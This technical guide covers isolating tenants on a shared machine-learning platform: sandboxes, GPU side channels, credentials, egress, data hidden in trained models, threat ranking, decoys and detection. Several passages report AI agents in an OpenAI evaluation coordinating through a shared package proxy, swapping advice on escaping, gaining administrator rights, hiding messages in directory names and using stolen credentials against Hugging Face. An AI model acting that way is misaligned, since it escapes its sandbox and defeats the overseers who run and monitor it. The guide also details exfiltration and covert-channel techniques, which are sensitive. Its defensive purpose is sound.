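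gVisor, a sandbox developed by Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the node. This kernel is an ordinary program called the Sentry, which handles most system calls itself, while a helper called the Gofer deals with files. According to *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026), this design reduces exposure to flaws in the node's kernel. An attacker normally has to break the Sentry first and then attack the node's kernel through the few calls the Sentry can make.

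The extra layer adds delay. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20–40% to the time taken by sequential file reads. The AI agents in that deployment spent most of their time waiting for a language model, so the delay hardly mattered. A training job that spends an hour reading files sequentially would need 72 to 84 minutes for those reads with the same overhead.

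Firecracker and Kata Containers give a job a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Hostile code that takes over that kernel is still confined to the virtual machine. To reach the node, it has to break either the program that runs the virtual machine (the virtual machine monitor) or the virtualisation layer underneath. *SideKernel* (2026) lists AWS's Lambda and Fargate services and the agent-hosting platforms E2B and Vercel Sandbox among the users of this approach.

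Firecracker relies on KVM, a part of the node's Linux kernel, so the operator still has to trust that kernel. Moore and Zenla cite attacks on Kata and Firecracker that exploited the way those systems forward operations to the kernel. They sell a competing product, Edera, but their objection is sound. Small virtual machines expose much less of the node's kernel to attackers, but they still expose some of it.

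In Moore and Zenla's measurements, a Docker container started in 381 milliseconds, while Edera's virtual machines took 740 milliseconds longer and ran processor tasks 2.14% more slowly. They found Edera's performance comparable to that of Kata and Firecracker. The extra start-up time is only about 0.02% of an hour-long training job, but it is a real problem for very short tasks. *Sandlock* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent's Python call that takes 50 milliseconds, and 740 milliseconds is almost 15 times that. A preview worker could avoid repeating the delay for every file by opening all the files from one upload in the same virtual machine.

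Firecracker and Kata also need virtualisation hardware, which many rented cloud machines don't provide because they are virtual machines themselves. The operator may have to rent physical machines instead. On AWS these start at over $4 an hour, compared with less than one cent for the smallest virtual machine. The physical machines are far larger, but a small operator may not have enough jobs to fill one.

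A dedicated node runs only one tenant's jobs. A tenant who escapes from a container there finds no other tenant's work, but can still reach the node's credentials and network connections. Giving each of the example platform's 2,000 tenants a permanent node would take 2,000 machines instead of 40. It is cheaper to assign a node to one tenant at a time and rebuild it before the next one arrives, since the previous tenant may have altered it.

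| Isolation | What an attacker must break to reach other tenants | Measured or listed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The node's kernel, or the privileged software that starts containers | The baseline, with a start of about 0.4 seconds |
| gVisor | The Sentry, then the node's kernel | 2–5 milliseconds per connection and 20–40% on sequential reads in one deployment |
| Small virtual machine | The virtual machine monitor or KVM | About 0.7 seconds at the start and 2% of processor speed, from Edera's figures |
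| Dedicated node | The control plane, another service on the network or the cloud provider's own isolation | A whole machine, from $4 an hour for a physical one on AWS |

Small virtual machines are the sensible default for tenants who are strangers to each other, and gVisor is a reasonable substitute where the hardware doesn't support them. Poor configuration can undo the protection of either. For example, a virtual machine with the node's disk attached protects the node less than a carefully restricted container does.

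Tenants can also learn about each other without escaping their sandboxes. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* examines leaks through the page cache, where the node keeps recently read files in memory. gVisor doesn't necessarily make private copies of the node's files, so two tenants may read the same cached copy. By timing a read, one tenant may be able to tell whether someone else recently opened that file, and so could learn which public model a competitor uses. Giving each tenant separate copies of files prevents this but uses more disk space and memory.

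### Sharing a graphics processor

Graphics processors (GPUs) are often the most expensive part of a machine-learning platform, so operators have a strong reason to share them. GPUs also have their own memory, drivers and set-up software, which an operator has to assess separately from the main processor's isolation.

Many platforms use the NVIDIA Container Toolkit to connect containers to GPUs. In 2025 Wiz found a critical flaw in it, CVE-2025-23266, which let a malicious container take full control of the host machine. The Hacker News (2025) reports that a couple of months earlier Wiz had described a way around the fix for a previous flaw in the toolkit, which could also have led to a complete takeover. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes another flaw from 2026, a timing error in versions up to 1.19.0 that could let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges. Version 1.19.1 fixes it.

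These flaws matter most on platforms where tenants supply their own container images, because the toolkit processes those images with high privileges on the node. If a tenant has a virtual machine with its own GPU, the toolkit can run inside that machine, where the tenant gains much less by exploiting the toolkit. Wiz similarly advises against relying on containers as the only barrier.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) is an NVIDIA feature that divides one GPU into partitions for different tenants. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) tested it on the GH200, a module that combines a GPU with a main processor. The GH200 counts how often the GPU reads each region of main memory. By default, after 256 reads, the driver moves the data to the GPU's own memory, where access is faster.

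All the partitions share one pool of counters. A spying job can read a page 254 times, wait, and then read it twice more. If the page doesn't move, the GPU has probably discarded the job's count because other programs used so many counters. In the experiments, this happened after another program had accessed about 360 to 380 pages, whether or not the two programs were in separate partitions.

Two cooperating jobs could use the counters to send each other about 8,500 bits a second with an error rate of 1.5%. At that speed, a megabyte takes about 16 minutes and a 5 GB model about 54 days, so the channel is suited to stealing keys and passwords. A job spying on a neighbour without its cooperation could tell ten GPU programs apart with 94% accuracy. It could also use a second leak, in the shared driver, to identify which language model a neighbour was running with about 90% accuracy and to estimate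 the length of a prompt to within 4.6 tokens on average.

NVIDIA told the researchers that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, the connection between the processors. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack doesn't require tenants to share it. The spy never reads a neighbour's data, but an operator using MIG on a GH200 still can't guarantee that nobody can tell what a tenant is running. The tenants in the experiments shared one driver, so the results are weaker evidence about systems where each tenant has a separate one.

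Other attacks on GPUs change data. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on a GPU. It flipped eight bits on an NVIDIA A6000 and showed that such changes could reduce a model's accuracy by up to 80%.

In May 2026, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues) demonstrated a more dangerous version of the attack, which flips bits in the GPU's page tables, where the memory each program may use is recorded. An ordinary GPU program could then read other programs' memory, including model weights and cryptographic keys, and eventually gain full control of the host machine.

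Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stopped these early attacks. It uses extra bits to correct single-bit errors and detect double-bit errors. But it can slow a GPU by up to 10% and use 6% of its memory, and the GPUBreach paper reports that two cloud providers left it off by default on such cards.

ECC is no longer enough to protect a GPU from bit flips. With ECC off, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flipped bits per gigabyte on four types of workstation GPU, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With ECC on, an A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each such error stops every program on the GPU, and recovery in a cloud can take up to 20 minutes. The researchers also gained full control of the host with ECC on, partly because the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects an uncorrectable error.

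OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, passed on NVIDIA's response to its members. NVIDIA recommends combining ECC with an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can access. It also advises using data-centre GPUs where security matters more and monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets. NVIDIA expects an IOMMU to block or substantially limit the route to the host. That may be too optimistic, because GPUBreach corrupted driver data that the GPU had permission to change and used this to take over a host with an IOMMU enabled.

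All the cards in the GPUThor tests use GDDR6 memory. When they published in May, the GPUBreach researchers knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack on the HBM memory in server GPUs. Operators should therefore turn on both protections and still avoid sharing GDDR6 workstation cards between strangers.

A GPU may also contain data from the previous job if nothing has cleared its memory. The operator can check this by filling the memory with a known pattern, ending the job and searching for the pattern from another tenant's job. The operator should repeat the test after a crash, when the normal clean-up may not run. Until the pattern is consistently absent, the operator should reset the GPU between tenants.

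### Credentials for one job

Even a perfectly isolated job can do great damage with the wrong credential. On the example platform, every job has a key to the files of all 2,000 tenants. The operator can replace it with a separate credential for each job:

1. When a tenant submits a job, the control plane checks that the tenant may use the requested dataset and output folder.
2. It issues a credential that can read that dataset and write to that folder, and expires after 15 minutes.
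3. A service outside the job renews the credential for as long as the job runs.
4. When the job ends, the control plane stops the renewals and cancels the last credential.

The credential's short lifetime limits what a thief can do after the job ends. It helps less while the job is running, because hostile code in a three-week training run can use the renewed credential for three weeks. Restricting the credential to the files the job needs therefore matters more than making it expire quickly.

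Tenants also bring their own credentials. Kinetic, the tool for running Python functions on Google Cloud, packages a user's source files for each job. It warns the user if the files include private keys or stored passwords, but still uploads them unless the user excludes them. A platform for untrusted users should refuse such an upload by default and offer a separate place to store secrets.

The platform can also keep the credential outside the job. The job sends its request to a broker, which checks it, adds the credential and passes it on. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that other sandboxes for AI agents don't provide this. Hostile code can still make any request the broker allows, but it can't copy the credential and use it elsewhere.

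None of this helps if the job can get a more powerful credential from the metadata service. The operator should block all jobs and workers from reaching the service's address, using a rule that they can't change. The node's own account should also have very few permissions, in case an attacker escapes from a job and uses that account.

### Admission rules, accounts and the image registry

Admission rules should refuse dangerous requests, such as those for privileged mode or host mounts, whether they come from tenants or the platform's own components. The privileged pod in the July attack came from a storage driver's account.

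A few components, such as storage and GPU drivers, need high privileges. The operator can exempt each one by its exact image and account, and keep them in a namespace where neither tenants nor ordinary workers can start anything. Exempting a whole namespace without restricting who can use it would let a compromised worker start its own privileged container there.

Each worker needs its own account with limited permissions, and no worker should be able to create workloads or change permissions. The control plane should run on different nodes from the tenants' jobs, because an attacker who escapes from a job onto its node can also use any powerful account that other workloads use there.

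The image registry should be read-only for jobs, but some other component has to write to it. If that is the build worker, the obvious choice, a tenant can use the worker's write permission by putting hostile commands in the build instructions it runs, as Wiz researchers did with a Hugging Face app in 2024.

In a safer design, the build worker leaves the finished image in temporary storage, and a separate publishing service copies it to that tenant's part of the registry without running it. Only the operator's release process can change the standard job image, and each change needs approval from two people. Jobs should also pin each image to its cryptographic hash.

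### Closing the network

Default-deny egress means a job can't open an outgoing connection unless a rule allows it. Most jobs on the example platform need to reach storage and a source of software packages. A training job spread over several machines also needs connections between its own parts, but not to other tenants' jobs.

Operators often allow approved sites by domain name. *Tracekit Box* lists four well-known weaknesses of this method. The table's last column gives a standard way to deal with each.

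| Weakness | How data or connections get through | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| DNS, the system that looks up names | A program hides data in the names it looks up, and the attacker's name server receives them | Answer lookups only for approved names |
| Names that lead inside | A name resolves to an internal address or the metadata service | Reject internal addresses after the lookup |
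| DNS rebinding | The name changes its address between the check and the connection | Connect to the exact address that passed the check |
| Domain fronting | The encrypted connection names an approved site, but the request inside it names another | Decrypt the traffic and compare the two names |

The last remedy is intrusive because the operator can then read the tenant's traffic. It is usually better to approve fewer sites and, where possible, to allow only downloads from them.

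A package mirror removes the most common reason jobs need internet access, but it is also an attractive target because every job connects to it. The agents in OpenAI's test environment ran in separate containers but shared a package proxy called Artifactory. Horatau reports that many of the agents used the same credential and all of them could write to the proxy.

In May 2026, an agent that couldn't complete its task left a note on the proxy asking other agents for a missing file. By the end of the month, agents were using the proxy to exchange advice, including on how to get out. They didn't need a software flaw to do this. By 26 June, they had found a flaw that gave them administrator rights. After the proxy failed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline and removed the shared credential from new runs. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and a day later the agents were exchanging messages again by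 putting them in directory names.

The operator can prevent this by splitting the mirror into a downloader, which has internet access but no connection to tenants, and a read-only package server, which tenants can reach but which has no internet access. If a tenant asks for a package that the server doesn't have, the request should wait for approval, because forwarding it automatically would let a job send data out by encoding it in the names of packages that don't exist.

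The operator should also rebuild the mirror after a break-in. According to Horatau, material for signing credentials was still readable in OpenAI's cache after the first intrusion. Another model found it on 19 July and used it to gain administrator access again.

### Data hidden in a trained model

A training job with no network connection must still deliver a model, and the model can carry stolen data. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) introduced this attack, in which the attacker supplies the training code but can't see the data, watch the training or communicate with the code while it runs. The attacker later obtains the finished model or permission to query it.

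The simplest version hides data in the least significant bits of each weight, which have almost no effect on the model's predictions. A model with ℓ weights and b spare bits in each can hold ℓb bits. One text classifier in the study had 2.6 million weights with 22 spare bits each, giving it room for about 57 million bits. This was enough to store 70% of its training data in compressed form, and the classifier's accuracy hardly changed.

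Song and colleagues also hid data during training, by steering the model's weights towards values or plus and minus signs that encoded the data. The code for this looks like regularisation, a standard way to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely, so a reviewer could easily mistake it for that.

An attacker who can only query the model needs a different method. The malicious code adds invented examples to the training data and encodes the secret in their labels. Later the attacker submits the same examples and reads the labels from the model's answers. Song and colleagues recovered 17 faces this way from a model that gave only two possible answers. Each face took 10,000 queries, one per bit, so all 17 took 170,000. A limit of 1,000 queries a day would make this take 170 days, unless the attacker used several accounts.

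Language models give longer answers, which can hold more hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes how harmless-looking text can encode this data in its punctuation or choice of synonyms.

Overwriting the spare bits with random ones, as Song and colleagues suggested, destroys any data stored there. *GrayShield* (2026) turns this into a defence that needs no training data. Its measure of success is the share of hidden bits an attacker can still recover correctly. Guessing gets about half of them right, so a fall from 100% to 50% means the message is gone.

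Data hidden in other places needs stronger treatment. In *Mitigating Data Exfiltration Attacks through Layer-Wise Learning Rate Decay Fine-Tuning*, Thellier, Li and colleagues (2025) retrained models briefly before release, changing the early layers most. In a test on a model that had secretly memorised chest X-rays, this reduced the similarity between the stolen and original images from 85% to 21%, where 100% means identical. The model did its official task as well as before. But against a second attack, the retraining left one model much worse at its task.

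A year later, in *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement*, the same team (Thellier, Li and colleagues, 2026) described an attack that survives this defence. The attacker compresses each image into 512 numbers that resemble a model's random starting weights, puts them into the model, and then trains it normally. A 30 MB model could hold 99 brain scans. In a test with fewer images, the 2025 defence reduced the recovered images' similarity to the originals only from 83% to 68%. The recovered images are approximate, and the team did not test whether anyone could identify a patient from them.

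Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, use a more direct method that places images in selected weights and stops training from changing them. The images remained recognisable after the researchers reduced the weights' precision, removed 30% of them and trained the model further. The researchers also gave the malicious code to 30 final-year software students. Five tried to inspect it, and one found the hidden function with the help of an AI code reviewer. The students knew little about deep learning, so professionals might do better, but an operator shouldn't count on tenants to notice such code.

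Both teams suggest rearranging a model's weights before release. The units within a layer can be reordered without changing the model's answers, and an attacker would then look for the data in the wrong places. Neither team tested this, and an attacker might add markers that reveal the original order. Another option is differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can affect a model, but it often makes medical models less accurate. It also has to be applied during training, so malicious training code could leave it out.

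Since no cleaning method is reliable, it is safest to treat a model as confidential if untrusted code trained it on confidential data. Only people who are allowed to see the data should receive the model or query it. If the owner wants to publish a model, the operator can train a new one with code it trusts.

Sometimes a much smaller output is enough. A researcher comparing training methods may need only an accuracy score, and a score with 10,000 possible values carries at most about 13 bits. A thousand such scores could still leak about 1.6 KB, enough for several passwords, so the platform should also limit the number of runs. The same limits have to cover logs and error messages, or the code can leak data through them instead.

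### What users will put up with

Tenants want to install packages from the internet, bring their own container images and start work within seconds. Some of these demands are easier to meet safely than they seem. To avoid making tenants wait for a machine to start, the operator can keep a few clean virtual machines running, give each to one job and destroy it afterwards. Recording connections for a week without blocking them will show which sites jobs actually use.

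The processing overhead is also moderate. Moore and Zenla cite earlier work in which the lowest overhead for virtual machines was 5%. At that rate, the example platform would need about 42 nodes to do the work its 40 do now. Internet access and shared GPUs are harder to provide safely, and the right choice depends on the tenant.

The operator can sort jobs into tiers, considering the sensitivity of the submitter's data as well as the submitter's trustworthiness. A well-known hospital may be an unlikely attacker, but its data needs strong protection from others.

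| Tier | Isolation | GPU | Network | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial users | Small virtual machine | A whole one for a limited time, reset afterwards | Storage and package mirror | The operator's only |
| Paying tenants | Small virtual machine | A whole one, or a partition if the tenant accepts some leakage | Also approved sites | Their own |
| Confidential data | Dedicated node | A whole one | Storage only | Reviewed and fixed to a hash |
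| One team with shared data | Restricted containers | Shared within the team | Approved sites and package mirror | The team's own |

Tiers must not share nodes, registry permissions or credentials. If trial jobs can run on the nodes reserved for confidential data, the data is only as safe as the trial tier's isolation. A tenant who moves up a tier should also get new credentials and fresh machines, because hostile code from an earlier job may still be on the old machines.

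Exceptions can quickly undo this arrangement. Suppose a paying tenant needs a privileged container for a debugging tool, and the operator allows it on the shared nodes. If the job starts ten times a day on a randomly chosen node, it will run on about 33 of the 40 nodes within a week. An attacker who had hijacked the tenant's account could have controlled each of those nodes in turn. Restricting the job to one dedicated node would solve the tenant's problem and require only one machine.

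Many exceptions also outlast the problem they were meant to solve. Each should have a named owner and an expiry date, after which the control plane removes it. If several tenants keep asking for the same exception, the operator should build a safe way to meet that need, such as a debugging tool that works without privileged mode.

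## Ranking the threats and testing the result

The operator of the example platform now has more repairs to make than it can start at once. It can rank them by how much each would reduce the blast radius, which is the number of tenants one hostile job could affect.

### Counting the affected tenants

A hostile notebook on the current platform has the shared storage credential, so it can affect all 2,000 tenants. If the operator first moves every job from a container into a small virtual machine, the notebook can still affect all 2,000, because it still has the credential and does not need to escape the virtual machine.

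If the operator keeps ordinary containers but gives each job its own credential, the number falls to 1, the tenant whose account started the notebook. An attacker who escapes onto the node can then affect the 50 tenants there. Let a be the number of tenants affected without an escape, b the number affected after one, and e the probability of escape. The expected number is

E = a + (b − a)e

At an assumed 10% chance of escape, the expected number of tenants reached is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. But if the node's own credential gives access to the whole cluster, an escape again reaches 2,000 tenants, and the expected number is 1 + 1,999 × 0.1 = 200.9. The table also uses an assumed 1% chance of escape for small virtual machines.

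| Credentials | Isolation | Without an escape | After an escape | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared storage credential | Containers | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Shared storage credential | Small virtual machines | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| One per job, powerful node credential | Containers | 1 | 2,000 | 200.9 |
| One per job, powerful node credential | Small virtual machines | 1 | 2,000 | 21.0 |
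| One per job, limited node credential | Containers | 1 | 50 | 5.9 |
| One per job, limited node credential | Small virtual machines | 1 | 50 | 1.5 |

The operator should therefore replace the storage credential first, then limit the node's credential, and then strengthen isolation. The 10% figure is invented, but this order doesn't depend on it. Better isolation would have to make escapes about 41 times rarer (1,999 ÷ 49) to help as much as limiting the node's credential, however likely escapes were to begin with.

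The invented probability of escape matters more when the operator is deciding whether small virtual machines are worth their cost. Once the node's credential is limited, a 0.1% chance of escape gives an expected 1.05 affected tenants, which leaves almost nothing for the virtual machines to prevent. A 50% chance gives 25.5. The operator can try a low value and a high one, and look for better evidence only if the decision changes between them.

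An average can also hide the outcome that matters most. The average of 200.9 tenants combines a 90% chance that an attack affects one tenant with a 10% chance that it affects all 2,000. A company that couldn't survive the second outcome should rank threats by their worst case as well as by their average.

Escapes are also correlated, because an exploit that works on one node will probably work on every node with the same kernel. An attacker who starts 70 jobs on randomly chosen nodes will land on about 33 of the 40 nodes, exposing roughly 1,650 tenants. Something similar happened with the template flaw in July 2026, when, according to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset workers.

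The count from the preview worker stays at 2,000 until the operator removes the worker's write access to the image registry. That fix belongs at the top of the list, alongside the storage credential, and is probably less work.

The power of a node's credential is easy to underestimate. One of the July agents took a node's credential and could read only that node and its pod, and OpenAI reports that the cluster refused its requests for secrets. But other agents on the same kind of worker used the node to get tokens for more powerful accounts, so b has to include everything those accounts can reach, not just the tenants on one node.

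The other is a, the number affected without an escape. senyuuri describes how Wiz researchers uploaded a malicious model to Replicate, a model-hosting service, and found themselves in a well-restricted container with no Kubernetes account. But the container shared a network connection with a neighbouring one, which was logged in to a queue holding many customers' requests. The researchers could interfere with that login to read other customers' inputs and change their results. They had no powerful credential and never escaped, yet a was far more than 1. A shared queue, cache or database should count as part of a job's reach unless a test has shown otherwise.

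### Three finished entries

A threat entry describes one attack in enough detail for someone to block it and later check that it is still blocked. These three cover the largest numbers in the calculation.

| | Notebook reads everyone's files | Dataset replaces the job image | Model escapes to its node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Self-registered trial user | Any tenant who can upload a dataset | Someone with a tenant's stolen token |
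| Execution point | A notebook cell | Preview worker, when it reads the dataset's configuration | Model server, when it loads the model |
| Path | Shared storage credential, then all stored files | Worker account, then the image registry, then every new job | Kernel flaw, then the node, then the accounts of other programs on it |
| Harm | Theft of 2,000 tenants' data and models | Hostile code in 2,000 tenants' jobs; stolen data and falsified predictions | Control of 50 tenants' jobs, or all 2,000 through a powerful account |
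| Control | A credential for each job that opens only that job's files | A separate preview account that can't write to the registry | Small virtual machines, and no powerful accounts on tenants' nodes |
| Owner | Head of storage | Head of data processing | Head of cluster operations |
| Test | From a trial notebook, try to read a marked file that belongs to a second test tenant | From the preview worker, try to replace a test image | Start with full control of a test node and try to read secrets used elsewhere |

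Each owner is one person, because a control that two teams share tends to lapse when each assumes the other is checking it. Each test has a definite result, because the platform either refuses the request or doesn't. The last test deliberately skips the escape, because testers may spend weeks looking for a kernel flaw, find none, and learn little about what happens when somebody else has one.

The harm field should cover disruption as well as theft. Smith and Ingram's list of attackers' aims includes slowing an AI system down and flooding its users with false alarms. An attacker who controls the job image could do either to a tenant's fraud detector without stealing anything. An entry that mentions only theft would lead the operator to watch only for outgoing data.

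The path field should include every step, even those that look harmless once an earlier step is blocked. At SAP AI Core, Wiz researchers first ran a job that got around the network restrictions by using the proxy's user ID. According to senyuuri, they then found a logging service that returned storage keys in plain text, shared drives with customers' training data that were open by default, and an installation service that required no login and let them take control of the cluster. Blocking only the user ID would have left these weaknesses open to the next attacker who reached the internal network.

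### Testing from the inside

A test of these entries starts where Praetorian's testers started, with an ordinary account. The testers need two, one to attack from and one to act as the victim. They also need a shell in each background worker, since waiting for them to find a parser bug would waste most of their time. The exercise then runs as follows:

1. The operator puts marked files, a private model and a running notebook in the victim's account.
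2. From each starting point, the testers attempt every call that the threat entries forbid, and record which ones succeed.
3. They copy one working credential out of the job and keep it.
4. The operator's normal on-call staff respond, without knowing the date in advance.
5. After the staff report that they have revoked the attacker's access, the testers try the copied credential again from another machine.

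Testers should call the platform's APIs directly rather than through its web pages. Google's Vertex AI console greyed out the option to export large language models. But senyuuri explains that researchers found a customized model's adapter layers, its most valuable part, in storage that a service account could read. The same source describes notebooks in Microsoft's Azure Cosmos DB that served requests without a login. Anyone who knew a workspace's ID, which Microsoft didn't treat as a secret, could read and change its notebook. A tester with two accounts would find this flaw in minutes by using one to request the other's notebook.

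Two delays are worth measuring: how long after the first forbidden call a person is alerted, and how long after the alert the copied credential stops working. Since the July incident, OpenAI has aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying behaviour by its own models. Staff who can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false are expected to pause the activity. A platform that met the same targets might still leave a hostile job running for an hour. At 100 MB a second, the job could copy 360 GB in that time, so fast detection can't replace limiting what the credential can access.

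The exercise should include the clean-up. SANS, a security-training organisation, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images because its staff could not tell leftover benchmark code from real malware. An operator should know how long such a rebuild takes before it needs one. Commercial AI models also refused to analyse Hugging Face's attack logs, so the company advises operators to have a vetted model ready that can run on their own machines. Operators can quickly check whether their chosen model will analyse such logs by giving it the logs from the exercise.

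The simplest checks need to run more often than once a year. OpenAI points out that gaps often come from several unrelated changes over days or weeks, none of which looks relevant to security. The forbidden calls in the three entries are short scripts, so the operator can run them every night and page the owner if one succeeds.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, or honey token, looks like a real key but opens nothing and raises an alarm when anyone uses it. Rob T. Lee of SANS argues for decoys because the early probing in the July attack produced many weak signals, each below the threshold for escalation. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee co-wrote, recommends fake accounts, credentials, package registries and whole decoy clusters.

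Decoy keys are attractive mainly because they raise few false alarms, since no legitimate program has a reason to use one. By contrast, a model scanner that flags 1% of harmless uploads makes its real discoveries hard to find among the false alarms. Backup tools and secret scanners may still read the file that contains the decoy key, so the alarm should go off when something uses the key, not when something reads the file.

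Decoys work best where an attacker has many secrets to choose from. If an operator hides a key among d decoys that look just like it, and the attacker tries the keys in random order, the chance of using at least one decoy before the real key is d/(d + 1), which is 75% for three decoys and 90% for nine. The formula doesn't apply to an ordinary job with a single credential in the usual place, because the attacker can guess which one is real.

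The July agents might well have set off such an alarm. OpenAI reports that one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and checked that the accounts had write access before sharing them with other agents. Another workload confirmed that a stolen pair of cloud-storage keys was valid. If any of these credentials had been a decoy, checking it would have revealed the intruder before it did anything else with it.

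Cox (2026), in *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach*, quotes advice that OpenAI gave defenders at the Black Hat security conference: decoys also slow agents down by making them doubt what they find. Cox sells decoys, so has a commercial interest in this claim. A more cautious agent might simply avoid any key it can't explain, but that would still help the operator because the agent would avoid some real keys too.

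On the example platform, the operator could put a different decoy in each worker's environment, in the cluster's secret store and on each node. An alarm then shows which machine the attacker has reached. The testers shouldn't know where the decoys are, or the exercise won't show whether the decoys work.

### Signals worth watching

Decoys catch only attackers who use them. The operator also needs alerts on ordinary activity, and the control plane's job records are a weak source for these. As senyuuri notes, loading a model and running a training job are expected events, so a log records that a job ran but not whether it attacked its neighbours. Elastic recommends combining process logs from the nodes with audit logs from Kubernetes and the cloud provider. The table lists some of Elastic's detection rules, with common innocent causes of the alerts.

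| Signal | Where to look | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| A worker starts a shell, a download tool or a decoder | Node's process log | Normal in notebooks, but rare in a preview worker |
| A program reads its account token or collects environment variables | Node's file and process logs | A library that calls Kubernetes when it starts |
| An account lists its own permissions or requests tokens for other accounts | Kubernetes audit log | An administrator fixing a fault |
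| One account reads many secrets in a short time | Kubernetes audit log | A deployment or backup tool |
| Someone creates a privileged pod or mounts the node's files | Kubernetes audit log | An approved storage or GPU driver |
| A cloud credential checks its own identity for the first time, or appears at a new address | Cloud audit log | New automation |
| A program encodes or splits data, then contacts an unfamiliar domain | Process and network logs | A compressed upload |

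Sorting machines by role removes most of the harmless cases, because a shell is unremarkable in a notebook but justifies waking someone up if it appears in a preview worker. Elastic also considers detecting a single outcome more durable than detecting a sequence, such as encoding followed by a connection, because an attacker can break up a sequence more easily.

A good alert doesn't help if the person who receives it decides it doesn't matter. On 27 June, nearly two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program tries many network addresses in search of open services. Staff traced it to agents that were using the package proxy to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call team advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped.

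The alert that finally led OpenAI to act came on 19 July and concerned unusual identity-related calls by the proxy's accounts. The port-sweep alerts were also accurate, so the difference in response doesn't show that only identity alerts work. By July, Hugging Face had also disclosed its break-in, and OpenAI had already contacted the company about it. For each signal, the operator should write down in advance what the on-call person must stop, so that nobody has to judge a signal's importance alone at night.

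### What ATT&CK, ATLAS and NIST cover

Public catalogues can help a team find attacks and signals it has missed. MITRE's ATT&CK lists methods that real attackers have used, grouped by tactic, meaning the attacker's goal at that stage. Its Containers matrix covers attacks on containers and systems such as Kubernetes. Microsoft (2021) explains that parts of this matrix came from the company's own Kubernetes matrix, although MITRE merged some techniques and left others out. For example, MITRE merged two kinds of host mount into a technique called Escape to Host.

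That technique closely matches the third threat entry. MITRE's *Escape to Host* lists an attacker's next steps, which a team can draw as arrows from a node on its permission graph.

The Containers matrix, as MITRE listed it in August 2026, has ten tactics and 38 entries. Only one entry covers lateral movement, or spreading from one system to another, although this made up most of the July attack. The matrix has no tactics for collecting data, taking it out or controlling hostile code remotely. An operator should therefore use the full Enterprise matrix, which has 15 tactics. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that version 20, released on 13 October, also includes 703 detection strategies and 1,770 more specific analytics. These are a good source of further rows for a table of signals.

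ATLAS is MITRE's equivalent of ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. MITRE (2026) lists 16 tactics in its July data, including one for lateral movement that it added in October 2025. Unlike ATT&CK's container entries, that tactic's description names model registries, notebooks and training pipelines as likely targets. Each technique has a maturity rating of Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. The ratings help with ranking, since an attack that criminals have carried out deserves attention before one that has worked only in a laboratory.

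The case studies in ATLAS are useful for the same reason. In its account of ShadowRay, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (MITRE CTID, 2024) reports that attackers abused Ray's job service for seven months. Security scans left the weakness out because its status was in dispute, so a team that relied on scan results to find threats would have missed it. Estimates put the value of the hijacked machines and computing time at almost $1 billion.

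*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes monthly releases and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one project. But the project's first scripts for imitating attacks deal with malicious prompts to company chatbots, so a platform operator has to write its own. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, also has gaps. MITRE's *AI Artifacts* describes models and datasets that carry hostile code, which is exactly the threat to a model hub, but the D3FEND page has no defences mapped to it.

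Elastic mapped the July attack to both catalogues, listing eight techniques and sub-techniques from ATT&CK and three from ATLAS. That balance seems about right for a shared platform, because the way in is specific to machine learning and most of what follows is ordinary intrusion. An operator won't learn from either catalogue that every job holds the same storage credential, because they describe what attackers do, not how a particular platform grants permissions.

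Teams often colour in the matrix to show which techniques they can detect. *Containers Matrix*, a summary for practitioners, warns against marking a technique green after covering only one way of carrying it out, because most techniques have several. It also says that complete coverage isn't the goal. The example platform could detect all 38 container entries and still let a trial user use a valid credential to read 2,000 tenants' files.

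NIST approaches the problem through security controls, which it catalogues in Special Publication 800-53. An overlay is a selection of these controls adapted to a particular use. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes planned overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. In January 2026, NIST (2026) circulated an outline of the overlay for using and fine-tuning predictive AI, and asked for comments by mid-February.

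NIST renamed this project on 20 October but did not change its earlier documents, so a search may need both names. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026) explains that an executive order of 29 September told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

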